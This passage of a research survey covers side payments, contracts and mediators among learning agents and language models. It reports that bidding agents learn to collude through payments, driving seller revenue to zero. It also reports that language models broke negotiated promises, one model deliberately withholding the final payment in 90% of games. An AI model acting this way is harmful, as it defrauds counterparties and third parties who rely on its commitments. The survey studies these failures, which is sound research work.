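More generally, Kolumbus and colleagues prove that if the outcome with the highest welfare is an equilibrium and the agents are not reaching it, at least one player gains by promising payments that make it the only long-run outcome. This is because total welfare rises and the ongoing cost of the payments vanishes. That player therefore has a reason to pay even if it doesn't care about the group.

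With two players, every equilibrium in payment rules leaves both at least as well off as without payments. A player made worse off could return every payment it received and make no others, which would restore the original game. This argument fails with three or more players, because a player cannot undo payments between two others.

### Bidders who pay each other

Payments can also make players better off at the expense of someone outside the game. Kolumbus and colleagues' main example is an auction in which the bidders' agents can pay each other and the seller has no say.

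In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.5. If both bid their true values, the seller gets 0.5. The high-value bidder can change this by promising the other bidder two payments: a small amount if its own agent bids 1 and the other bids zero, and the maximum amount if its own agent bids anything except 1. Its agent therefore always bids 1. The other agent would lose money by outbidding it, so it bids zero and collects the small payment. Once the agents have learned to bid this way, the seller's revenue is zero.

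Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this is almost exactly an equilibrium for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. Another bidder could win only by compensating the first bidder's agent for the maximum payment, which would cost more than the item is worth.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Without payments, multiplicative-weights agents and similar learners can settle only on an outcome in which the high-value bidder wins at a price equal to the other's value. But the high-value bidder can offer to pay the other whenever it bids zero, and the most profitable offer is half of the lower value. Using Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas for bidders with values of 1 and 0.5, the average results per auction are:

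| | No payments | 0.25 for each zero bid |
|---|---|---|
| High-value bidder | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Low-value bidder | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Seller | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The total falls because the low-value bidder now wins about 18% of the auctions. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, the agents' bids closely followed the predicted pattern.

This offer isn't necessarily an equilibrium, since the low-value bidder might respond with promises of its own. But the high-value bidder can always return whatever it receives and make this offer instead, so it earns at least 0.56 in any equilibrium. Kolumbus and colleagues use this to prove that in every equilibrium with two bidders, both earn more than they would without payments and the seller earns less.

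Learning agents sometimes collude without payments, as in the pricing studies that Bertrand and colleagues cite. However, *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports simulations in which no-regret pricing agents settled on competitive prices, although collusion was also theoretically possible. Payments give individual bidders a reason to start colluding.

The bidders have escaped an equilibrium that was bad for them, but only by taking money from the seller. The law restricts such payments between competing firms, but software agents with their own funds might make them whenever doing so is profitable. Kolumbus and colleagues point to blockchain markets, where trading bots already pay to have particular transactions processed first. Some of the resulting strategies would be illegal in traditional markets.

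### When both players promise

If both players in the standard prisoner's dilemma promise $g$ for the other's cooperation, the first player expects

$$1 + 2q - p + g\,p - g\,q = 1 + (2-g)\,q + (g-1)\,p.$$

The slope in $p$ is $g-1$, so two learners both come to cooperate if $g$ is even slightly above 1. The two payments then cancel out and each player keeps 2. At exactly $g=1$, each player earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. Every outcome is therefore an equilibrium, including mutual cooperation, and the slope is zero, so it doesn't move the learners toward either action.

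When both players promise 1, neither can gain by changing its promise. If players 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, player 2 can secure $1+p$ by defecting, after paying what it promised. The total payoff is $2+p+q$, so player 1 gets at most $1+q$, which is never more than 2. When the promises are slightly above 1, a player can gain at most the excess by changing its promise.

In a prisoner's dilemma experiment with promised transfers, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) found that mutual cooperation was most likely when the two payments were identical. It was also much more likely when the payments brought the players' payoffs from mutual cooperation closer together than when they made those payoffs more unequal.

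Mutual promises fail, however, when the payoff for defecting alone is higher. Suppose a lone defector earns 3.5 instead of 3. Player 1 can then do better than mutual cooperation by committing itself to defect. It promises player 2 a huge sum if player 1 cooperates, which ensures that player 1 will defect. It also promises player 2 slightly more than 1 if player 2 cooperates while player 1 defects. Player 2 then cooperates, and player 1 earns almost 2.5 after paying player 2.

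Player 2 cannot prevent this with a promise of its own. If player 1 knows what player 2 has promised, it can cancel that promise by promising the same sums back, and then add the two promises above. Player 2 can do the same to player 1. Each can therefore secure almost 2.5 against any known promise, but together they can never earn more than 4, so at least one of them would always earn more by changing its promise. No pair of known promises can therefore sustain mutual cooperation.

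*Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) shows that binding promises of payment made before a game do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and making an agreement costs nothing. A player can use promises to encourage others to cooperate, but also to reshape the game in its own favour.

The cap in Kolumbus and colleagues' model changes the result, because player 2 can no longer outbid a player that has promised the maximum. With a payoff of 3.5 for defecting alone, there are two equilibria. In each, one player defects and pays the other to cooperate. Both players do better than under mutual defection, but their total payoff is 3.5 instead of 4.

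### A promise of 20 in a game of chicken

Promises can also do harm in a game that already has a good equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

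The best outcome is for player 1 to swerve and player 2 to go straight, which yields a total of 3. It is already an equilibrium, but player 1 would rather have the 2 it gets when the roles are reversed. It therefore promises to pay player 2 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −19, 22 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

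Going straight is now better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, because it earns 2 instead of 0 if player 2 swerves, and −10 instead of −19 if player 2 goes straight. Player 2's best response is to swerve and get 0. Player 1 has raised its own payoff from 1 to 2 and reduced the total from 3 to 2, without paying anything. The offer's purpose is to make swerving too expensive for player 1, although it looks generous to player 2.

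Player 2 can make the same kind of promise, to pay 20 if it swerves while player 1 goes straight. If both players promise at the same time, going straight becomes dominant for both and they lose 10 each, so they face a second game of chicken over who commits.

Kolumbus and colleagues proved that two players never lose from payments in equilibrium, but this guarantee does not apply here if promises have no limit, because the players then never reach an equilibrium in known promises. The proof relies on a player being able to cancel the other's payments. Player 2 could cancel the 20 by promising the same sum back, but player 1 would then have a reason to promise more. Each player can secure 2 against any known promise of the other, so an equilibrium would have to give them at least 4 in total, and the total is never more than 3.

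Restricting who can promise payments, or when, may help. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making binding offers can sustain some efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers cannot. In *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers*, Scheid, Jordan and colleagues (2025) arrange selfish learners in a tree, where each player's reward depends on the actions of those directly below it. If players can offer to pay those below them for particular actions, the whole tree can reach the best joint outcome.

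### Small promises over many stages

Geffner and colleagues let all players promise, but only a little at a time. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Each player promises payments for any outcomes it likes. Its promises for any one outcome may add up to no more than a small cap. It can pay other players or promise to destroy some of its own payoff.
2. Everyone sees the promises, which are binding and change the payoffs.
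3. The players vote on whether to make further promises. If all agree, they return to the first step.
4. Otherwise, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

In the chicken game, player 1 would have to promise more than 11 to make going straight dominant. With a cap of 1 per round, this would take twelve rounds, and player 2 could end the process after the first.

Their worked example is a game in which player 2 needs compensation:

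| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

If both play B, their total is 7, but player 2 always does better by playing A. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to play A and earn nothing. A single large promise from player 1 could make both playing B an equilibrium, but a promise of 1 is enough to stop player 2 from gaining by switching to A, so player 1 has no reason to offer more. Player 2 would then get −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both play A.

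With a cap of 1, player 1 can instead use six rounds of promises, each time promising player 2 one more unit if both play B. The payoffs when both play B change from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2, then 8 and −1, until they reach 4 and 3. The players then stop making promises and both play B. If either breaks the plan at any point, they stop making promises, both play A and earn 0.

This threat works because the cap lets a player who breaks the plan change the payoffs by at most 1 before the other player ends the process. A player who is the only one to leave the original equilibrium loses 2, so both playing A is still an equilibrium after any single deviation. This makes the plan a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

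Geffner and colleagues prove that staged promises work in nearly every finite game. If a division of the highest possible welfare gives every player more than some equilibrium of the original game does, staged promises with some small enough cap can achieve that division in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma that pays a lone defector 3.5, the players can therefore reach 2 each, although a single round of unlimited promises failed there.

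The theorem requires the original equilibrium to remain an equilibrium after small changes in the payoffs. Geffner and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 5 each at an equilibrium, but either could switch to another action alone and still earn 5. Player 1 can destroy that equilibrium with its first promises, however small the cap, and then end the process. Player 1 then gets at least 9, while player 2 gets only about 2.

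Players can also improve their outcome without paying each other, by promising to destroy some of their own payoff. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, both can gradually commit to giving up slightly more than 1 if they defect against a cooperator. Defecting alone then earns less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so the game becomes a stag hunt. If both cooperate, neither has to give up anything. Geffner and colleagues prove that such promises let players reach any outcome that is better for all of them than an equilibrium, but the promises cannot compensate a player who would lose from the best outcome.

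### What players would actually reach

Geffner and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only what is possible in equilibrium. They mention three reasons why players might not reach such an outcome. The plans may be too complicated to discover. Players may disagree about how to divide the gains, since many divisions are possible. The promises may also create new bad equilibria.

They consider these problems limited. Their proofs specify which promises to make, and players could agree on a default such as an equal split. No new equilibrium can be much worse than the original, because anyone can end the process after the first small promises. They also cite evidence that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests align.

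That last point is less reassuring for independent learners, which mostly failed to hunt together in Wang and colleagues' stag hunt. A learner in the staged game would also have to discover a sequence of promises that brings no reward until the end, and learn how to respond to every deviation. Geffner and colleagues don't test whether learners can do this. They also don't give a simple formula for how small the cap must be, and the number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks.

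The threat may also be less convincing in practice than in the proof. After five of the six promises in the worked example, player 1 would get 5 and player 2 would get 2 if both played B. If player 1 stopped there, the plan would require both to play A and earn nothing. But both playing B is already an equilibrium of the revised game, and it is better for both players. Player 1 might therefore stop one round early and expect player 2 to accept 2.

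Geffner and colleagues also consider a simpler safeguard, letting any player cancel all promises before the game begins. They regard it as unrealistic because players would need the power to void each other's binding contracts. Agreements that take effect only if everyone accepts them give each player a similar veto.

### Q-learners that pay for help

Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues trained two independent Q-learners with and without transfers in *History Matters* (August 2026), a paper on how agents delegate tasks. The agents took turns in 20-step episodes. On its turn, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to give the other 100. After 5,000 episodes without transfers, neither agent ever helped the other, and both earned 0.

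In the other version, each agent started with 1 unit of money. Before each turn, the waiting agent could pay its unit to the active agent, which then had to help. The agents learned to pay every time, so each helped on all ten of its turns and earned 990 per episode.

This is the full cooperative payoff, but it is little evidence of whether a promised payment can persuade a selfish learner. An agent that received the money had to help, so the payer in effect bought control of its partner's move. The money was also separate from the reward, so spending it did not directly reduce the payer's reward, although an agent with an empty balance could not buy help next time.

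The agents' memory also differed between the two conditions. Without transfers, they saw only whose turn it was and how many steps had passed, so they could not respond to a partner's earlier refusal by refusing to help it. With transfers, the money balances gave them some information about the past.

A test closer to Kolumbus and colleagues' model would take payments out of the payer's reward and still let the recipient refuse. Any payment between 1 and 100 would then make both agents better off. Lu and colleagues fixed the price at 1 unit of money and left open how agents should set prices themselves.

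## Contracts that every agent must accept

A player that makes a binding promise alone can be exploited, and it can also use the promise to trap the other player. Both risks are smaller if a deal takes effect only once every player has accepted it. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) adds such deals to games between learning agents. The contracts transfer reward between agents based on their actions, and the environment makes these transfers automatically once every agent has accepted.

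### A fine for defecting

Suppose a contract in the standard prisoner's dilemma makes a defector pay 1.5 to the other player:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the two fines cancel out. Cooperating now earns 0.5 more than defecting whatever the other player does, so two selfish learners learn to cooperate and neither pays the fine. Each earns 2 with the contract and 1 without it, so both prefer to sign.

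A fine gives the players the same payoffs as mutual promises to pay that amount for the other's cooperation, so any fine above 1 is enough. The two differ only in how they take effect. A player that bound itself to the fine alone would cooperate while its partner defected, and earn 0. Accepting a joint contract avoids this risk, because if the partner refuses, neither is bound and both still earn 1.

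Requiring consent also helps in the version where a lone defector earns 3.5 and unlimited one-sided promises could not sustain cooperation. A fine of 1.6 leaves a lone defector with 1.9 and a lone cooperator with 1.6, so cooperation is dominant. But the earlier problem could return if the players can add private promises after signing.

If the fine is very large (above 2), a player earns more when its partner breaks the contract than when its partner keeps it. The player cannot act on this incentive in a single round, but in a longer game it might try to provoke a breach.

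### Propose, accept or veto, then play

Haupt and colleagues' agents play a Markov game, which runs over many steps and in which the next state depends only on the current state and everyone's actions. The version with contracts starts with a negotiation:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from a fixed set. It may also propose no transfers at all.
2. Every other agent accepts the contract or vetoes it.
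3. If all accept, they play the game with the contract's transfers added to their rewards. After a single veto, they play the original game.

If the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$, agent $i$'s reward under a contract is

$$r_i(s,a) + t_i(s,a), \qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_i t_i(s,a) = 0.$$

Haupt and colleagues prove that if the set of contracts is rich enough and the agents observe the state fully, *every* subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises welfare. Contracts therefore eliminate the bad equilibrium, whereas many other devices only add a good one beside it.

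### Why no inefficient equilibrium survives

Let $W^*$ be the highest welfare the game allows, and let $d_i$ be what agent $i$ earns if there is no contract. The argument has four steps, with agent 1 as the proposer:

1. Each of the other agents can always veto, so agent $j$ ends up with at least $d_j$.
2. Transfers leave the total unchanged, so all the agents together earn at most $W^*$. The proposer can therefore earn at most $W^* - \sum_{j \neq 1} d_j$.
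3. The proposer can get as close to this limit as it likes. It offers a contract that prescribes the welfare-maximising behaviour and fines any agent that departs from it by more than the agent could gain. Fixed transfers then leave each of the others with slightly more than $d_j$. They all accept, and afterwards they all comply.
4. A proposer earning less than the limit could do better with such an offer, so in equilibrium it must earn the limit exactly. Adding the $d_j$ or more that each of the others gets brings the total to $W^*$.

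In the standard prisoner's dilemma, $W^*$ is 4 and each player earns 1 without a contract, so the limit is 3. The proposer can combine the fine of 1.5 with a fixed payment of 0.99 from its partner. Both players then cooperate, with the proposer earning 2.99 and its partner 1.01. In the exact equilibrium they get 3 and 1, and the partner accepts although it gains nothing.

### What each assumption does

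A *rich set of contracts* includes both the fines and the fixed transfers that the proposer needs. If the only contract available were a fine of 0.5, the players could sign it but would still defect.

*Full observation* and *detectable deviations* let the environment fine defectors and not cooperators. Suppose the environment collects a fine of $f$ from a defector with probability $h$, and wrongly from a cooperator with probability $e$. Defecting then costs $f(h-e)$ more in expected fines than cooperating, and this has to exceed the 1 that defecting gains. A fine of 1.5 works if the environment catches more than two defectors in three and never fines a cooperator. *Certain enforcement* matters for the same reason, since a fine that the environment collects only half the time has to be above 2. Higher fines can make up for weak detection, but only if the agents can pay them.

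The proposer also has to know what the others would earn without a contract. If it guesses too low, it asks for too much and provokes a veto.

With three or more players, it matters whether they answer a proposed contract at the same time or in turn. If they all answer at the same time, two of them may both veto a contract that would benefit everyone, because each expects the other to veto it anyway. If they answer in turn, the last one accepts any contract that leaves it better off, and the others can foresee this.

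Finally, play after a veto must not depend on which contract failed, or the players may miss the highest total payoff. For example, the game of chicken with a promise of 20 has two equilibria, with payoffs to players 1 and 2 of (2, 0) and (1, 2). Suppose the players go to the first equilibrium if player 1 proposes nothing, and to the second after any veto. Player 2 then rejects every contract that gives it less than 2. Since the total is never above 3, player 1 can get at most 1 from a contract, so it proposes nothing and gets 2. The total is 2 instead of 3, and the plan is subgame-perfect. Requiring strategies to depend only on the current state of the game rules this out, because the state after a veto is the same whichever contract was proposed.

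### Who gets the gain

The theorem guarantees the largest total but not a fair division. The proposer takes the whole gain for the same reason as in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or reject the proposal.

A designer can reduce the proposer's advantage. Drawing the proposer at random gives each player in the prisoner's dilemma 2 on average, though any single game is as lopsided as before. Leaving fixed transfers out of the set of contracts gives both players 2 every time, because a fine that nobody pays moves no reward between them. But players with unequal costs may need those transfers, since without them an agent that loses from the best outcome would veto the contract that leads to it.

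The starting point also affects fairness. A contract has to leave every agent at least as well off as it would be without one, so an agent that profits from harming the others must be paid to stop.

Letting several agents propose contracts can bring back inefficient equilibria, even though it might seem fairer. Suppose one contract gives player 1 a payoff of 2.9 and player 2 a payoff of 1.1, and a second contract swaps those payoffs. Each player signs one contract, and a contract takes effect only if both sign it. The players could settle on either contract, but there is also an equilibrium in which each signs its own favourite 95% of the time. They then sign the same contract in fewer than one game in ten, and each earns about 1.1 on average.

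Agents can also choose a single contract by voting. Tewolde and colleagues have each language model in a group draft a contract, and the group then picks one by approval voting.

### Learning what a contract is worth

The theorem assumes that agents already know how everyone will play under each contract, which learning agents don't know at the start. Two players that choose at random in the prisoner's dilemma average 1.5 each, and the fine of 1.5 does not change that, because they pay each other equally often. Signing therefore gains them nothing early in training. If the contract also includes the partner's payment of 0.99, the partner averages 0.51 with the contract and 1.5 without it, so it learns to veto. From then on it never plays under the contract, so it never learns that signing would eventually earn it more than mutual defection.

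Haupt and colleagues' answer is Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, which splits training into two phases:

- **Playing:** The training program draws contracts at random and imposes them. Each agent's policy takes the current contract as an input, so the agent learns how to behave under many different contracts.
- **Negotiating:** The program freezes those policies and trains the agents only to propose, accept and veto. Each contract now leads to settled behaviour, so an agent can tell what it is worth.

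The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a single policy learns to serve many different weightings of several goals.

Haupt and colleagues tested MOCA in single-move games and in longer simulations of traffic, pollution management and the use of a shared resource. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that agents in this line of research bargain only over a number in a contract whose form is fixed. The designer chooses that form, which requires already knowing what causes the dilemma. In Harvest, for instance, a designer might make agents pay for picking apples from nearly bare patches and let them negotiate only the price.

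In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran the released MOCA code on the standard prisoner's dilemma with 3 subtracted from every payoff. The agents settled on mutual defection after a few iterations, as ordinary PPO agents did. Zhu and colleagues explain that without a specially chosen set of contracts and hand-crafted rules, MOCA did not find a contract that all agents would accept. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns equilibria and assumes a rich set of contracts, but it shows that learners may not benefit from the guarantee unless someone prepares the contracts for them.

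Haupt and colleagues prove that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare, even when agents see only part of the state. They weigh this gain against the extra time it takes to explore a richer set.

### Contracts that bind actions

A contract can also fix the agents' moves without payments. In Zhu and colleagues' method, each agent proposes an action, sees the combined plan and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment executes the plan; otherwise, each agent chooses freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection remains one because an agent gains nothing by committing alone.

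To escape the bad equilibrium, Zhu and colleagues train each agent to account for how its proposal changes the others' decisions to commit. In one version, they also penalise proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement. The trained agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, but still defected when there was no agreement. They rejected plans in which they would cooperate and their partner would defect. In a public goods game, more than 99% of joint proposals were accepted by every player, both with two players and with ten. Each agent uses the others' policies, or estimates of them, in its own updates, so these are not fully independent learners.

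Without payments, a single agreement can achieve less. Zhu and colleagues also tested a game in which one player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2, and any other combination of moves gives both 0. No one-step plan benefits both players, so they would never agree to one. Agents that could commit to several steps at once learned to take turns. With payments, one step would be enough, because the player that gains 2 could hand over 1.5, leaving both with a gain of 0.5.

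An earlier paper, *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020), studies contracts that some players can sign without the rest. Three players started with five chips each. On its turn, a player had to give one chip to another player or throw it away. The player with the most chips at the end won a prize of 1, and ties split it. Independent learners threw away all their chips and got 1/3 each. Two players that swapped chips would get 1/2 each, but each is tempted to take the other's chips and give none back.

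Agents could then offer each other contracts of the form "you do this and I do that". If two offers matched, the environment blocked every other move. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two learned to swap chips and split the prize. When all three could, they competed for partners and rewards became erratic. The prize is always 1, so an alliance gains only what the third player loses, and that player would have rejected the deal if the rules had required its consent.

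Hughes and colleagues also tried a milder form of enforcement. Agents that signed a contract had six steps to fulfil it and received a penalty of 1 if they did not. At first this failed, because the agents were learning to sign and to play at the same time. Agents that still acted at random kept breaking their contracts, so they learned that signing leads to punishment and stopped offering contracts. The researchers fixed this by pushing agents into randomly chosen contracts during training, with a probability of at least one half for each agent. The agents first signed agreements to throw chips away, and later discovered agreements to swap them. They gave away fewer chips than under strictly binding contracts, probably because partners did not always deliver.

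### When nobody can see the action

Contracts that depend on actions are of little use if the actions are hidden. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models a payer that sees only the outcomes of an agent's actions. The payer promises a payment for each possible outcome, and payments cannot be negative.

When actions are hidden, a contract may have to pay an agent more than its work costs. Suppose a cleaner can work, at a cost of 1, or stay idle. The river ends up clean with probability 0.8 if the cleaner works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Working raises the chance of being paid by only 0.5, so the payment for a clean river has to be at least 2 to make the work worthwhile. At a payment of 2, a working cleaner receives 1.6 on average, which is 0.6 more than its cost.

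If a clean river is worth $v$ to the payer, the work raises welfare when $0.5v$ exceeds 1, or $v > 2$. But the payer gains from the contract only when $0.5v$ exceeds 1.6, or $v > 3.2$. When $v$ is between 2 and 3.2, both could be better off, but no contract of this type gets the river cleaned. If the payer could watch the cleaner, it would pay just over 1 for the work itself and the gap would close. The cleaner could also close the gap by paying a fee of up to 0.6 at the start, but this amounts to a negative payment.

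### Contracts that language models write

Language models can draft their own terms, so the designer no longer has to choose the form of the contract. Wyse and colleagues tested six models released in 2025, each playing against a copy of itself on a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Entering a square costs a chip of its colour, and each player starts with chips of only one colour. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. Players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but on average the models broke 32% of these promises when they came due. The rate ranged from 1% to 94% across models.

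In some games the players could negotiate a contract before moving. A judge model turned the agreed terms into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player that could not deliver scored 0. These contracts raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Contracts left in plain language did worse than contracts in code. With plain language, the judge reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with code and only 46% with plain language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither usually covered enough to finish. Players with a contract in code went on to arrange the missing help, but players with one in plain language made about half as many further arrangements. When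 the plain-language players turned down a trade, they nearly always gave the contract as the reason, even though it was insufficient, so having an agreement seems to have made them overconfident.

The division of the gains did not follow the theorem either, and it depended heavily on what the contract could cover. On some boards one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not, which gave the independent player the stronger bargaining position. With contracts in code, the weaker player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. Many of these contracts assigned both players the same number of squares. When the models negotiated over points instead, the terms became much more unequal, and in 39% of contracts on these uneven boards only one player received anything from the other.

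### Contracts without an enforcer

In all these experiments, the environment makes the agents comply. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) removes that enforcement. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in plain language and then carry it out over eleven weeks, alternating between payment and delivery, while ingredient prices vary and food can spoil.

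Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Their contracts were fairly efficient in settings without randomness, but in one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings agreed on terms that benefited both sides on average. Across all settings, about 15% of contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal, although the theorem assumes that agents veto such contracts. The models included clauses for handling unforeseen events, such as a clause that carries a shortfall over to the next delivery, only when the researchers prompted them to.

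To study compliance separately, Sajja and colleagues gave the models ready-made contracts and a partner that complied until the model broke the terms. Suppliers broke the contract first in 16% to 42% of games. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke it first in 90%, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. The supplier can punish a missed payment only by stopping deliveries, so it cannot punish one after the final delivery. This is the last-round problem of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

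Models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'.

Telling the models not to break the contract first, or reminding them that the two sides would do business again, cut such breaches to between 3% and 13% of games. This lowered the models' earnings, and as suppliers they earned much less than a benchmark program that complied as long as its partner did. An owner who cares only about profit would therefore have a reason to leave such instructions out, so Sajja and colleagues expect that reliable contracts between agents will need the backing of outside institutions.

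## Mediators and outside payers

Agents that cannot rely on each other's promises may still be able to rely on a third party. The third party can play on behalf of agents that ask it to, or pay agents for particular choices, and in both cases the agents remain free to ignore it.

### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

A mediator plays for those who delegate to it, by a rule it announces in advance. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. This gives each player a third option:

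| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating earns the same as defecting against a player who cooperates or defects directly. Against a player who delegates, delegating earns 2, while defecting earns 1. Delegating also always earns more than cooperating directly. If both players delegate, neither gains by changing, so the mediator creates an equilibrium with the highest possible welfare without moving any reward between them.

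Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone still earns 1. But that player loses nothing by delegating, whereas a player who hunts stag alone in the stag hunt takes a loss. Delegating beats defecting by exactly the probability that the partner delegates. A multiplicative-weights learner that starts with some chance of every action therefore never becomes less likely to delegate, and two such learners end up delegating.

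*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) developed the general theory. In symmetric games, where all players face the same choices and payoffs, there is always a mediator that makes the outcome with the highest welfare an equilibrium. The paper mainly studies a stricter requirement, that no group of players can gain by leaving together.

### Training the mediator alongside the agents

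In longer games, the best rule may be unknown in advance. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained the mediator together with the agents. Each agent had its own network and learned from its own reward. The mediator's reward was the total reward of the agents that delegated to it.

The first experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets −5. Without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator, they delegated to it about 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated 98% of the time when both agents delegated and at most 1% of the time when only one did. It learned this rule from its reward alone, because defecting is the best move it can make for a lone delegator.

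This simple mediator encourages free-riding when there are more players. In a three-player public goods game, contributing costs a player 1 and gives every player 2/3. If two players delegate, the mediator contributes for both, since each then earns 1/3 instead of 0. The third player then earns 4/3 by staying out, compared with 1 by joining.

Ivanov and colleagues then added two constraints. On average, a delegating agent must earn at least as much as it would outside the group, and an outsider must earn no more than it would inside. Whenever the agents' estimated rewards violate a constraint, training gives that constraint more weight. In the three-player game, when only two players delegate, the best mediator that meets both constraints contributes for them 75% of the time. The outsider then earns 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 on average, so it no longer gains by staying out. The trained mediator came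 close, at 77%.

| Players | Delegated, simple mediator | Reward | Delegated, constrained mediator | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| 10 | 16% | 1% | 96% | 83% |
| 25 | 12% | 1% | 93% | 82% |

Rewards are shares of what the group would earn if everyone contributed. In the ten-player game, a group gains by contributing only if it has at least six members. The simple mediator almost never contributed in this game.

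Longer delegation also helped. In a ten-turn public goods game where gains compound, three agents that could delegate one turn at a time earned 15% of the possible reward with the simple mediator and 48% with the constrained one. When they had to delegate for the whole game or not at all, they earned 96% and 99%. Whole-game delegation only has to benefit an agent on average over the game, not on every turn, but the agent gives up control for longer.

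Because delegation is voluntary, a mediator cannot always reach the highest total. Ivanov and colleagues added a move for player 2 to the standard prisoner's dilemma that gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 a payoff of 0. The simple mediator usually chose this move, so player 2 almost never delegated. The constrained mediator mixed it with mutual cooperation and reached a total of about 4.35. Using each outcome half the time would have given 4.5, the highest total possible with player 2's consent. A contract could reach 5, because player 1 could compensate player 2 for getting 0.

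These games are small, and training the mediator requires access to every agent's observations and rewards. Tewolde and colleagues instead had language models propose the mediator's rule themselves. *AI Mediators* (2025) argues for mediating earlier, when owners design their agents, because an agent's success depends on how other owners design theirs.

### A mediator that does not punish

In larger games, some proposed mediators use the players who delegate to punish those who do not. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant booking platform. If one diner chose for themselves, the mediator would send everyone else to the same restaurant, and all of them would suffer. Learners that are still exploring rarely all delegate at once, so they would mostly experience the punishment.

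Under their alternative, the Pareto mediator, each player names a move and says whether it wants to delegate. The mediator calculates what everyone would earn from the named moves, then looks for the outcome that gives the delegating players the highest total without leaving any of them worse off. Suppose both players delegate in the standard prisoner's dilemma. If both name defection, the mediator raises their payoffs from 1 each to 2 each. If one names cooperation and the other defection, it changes nothing, because any change would lower the defector's payoff. Naming defection and delegating is therefore an equilibrium that leads to mutual cooperation.

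With two players, delegating a move to this mediator is never worse than playing the move directly, but with more players it can be.

McAleer and colleagues tested both kinds of mediator in a two-agent version of Cleanup. At the start of each episode, PPO agents chose whether to delegate all their moves. They learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and the worse-off agent earned much more than without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, because the other agent had usually not delegated and the mediator's punishment then hurt both. However, the researchers had trained the mediators' policies beforehand, so the agents only had to learn whether to delegate, not how to share the work.

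The restaurant simulation tested what happens when the mediator misjudges what agents want. The platform used real ratings to predict how much diners would enjoy 300 restaurants. When the platform knew diners' preferences, the Pareto mediator did almost as well as a central planner that assigned every table. When unknown personal tastes mattered more than the predictions, the mediator did much better than the planner, because diners could decline to delegate.

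### Promises that cost nothing

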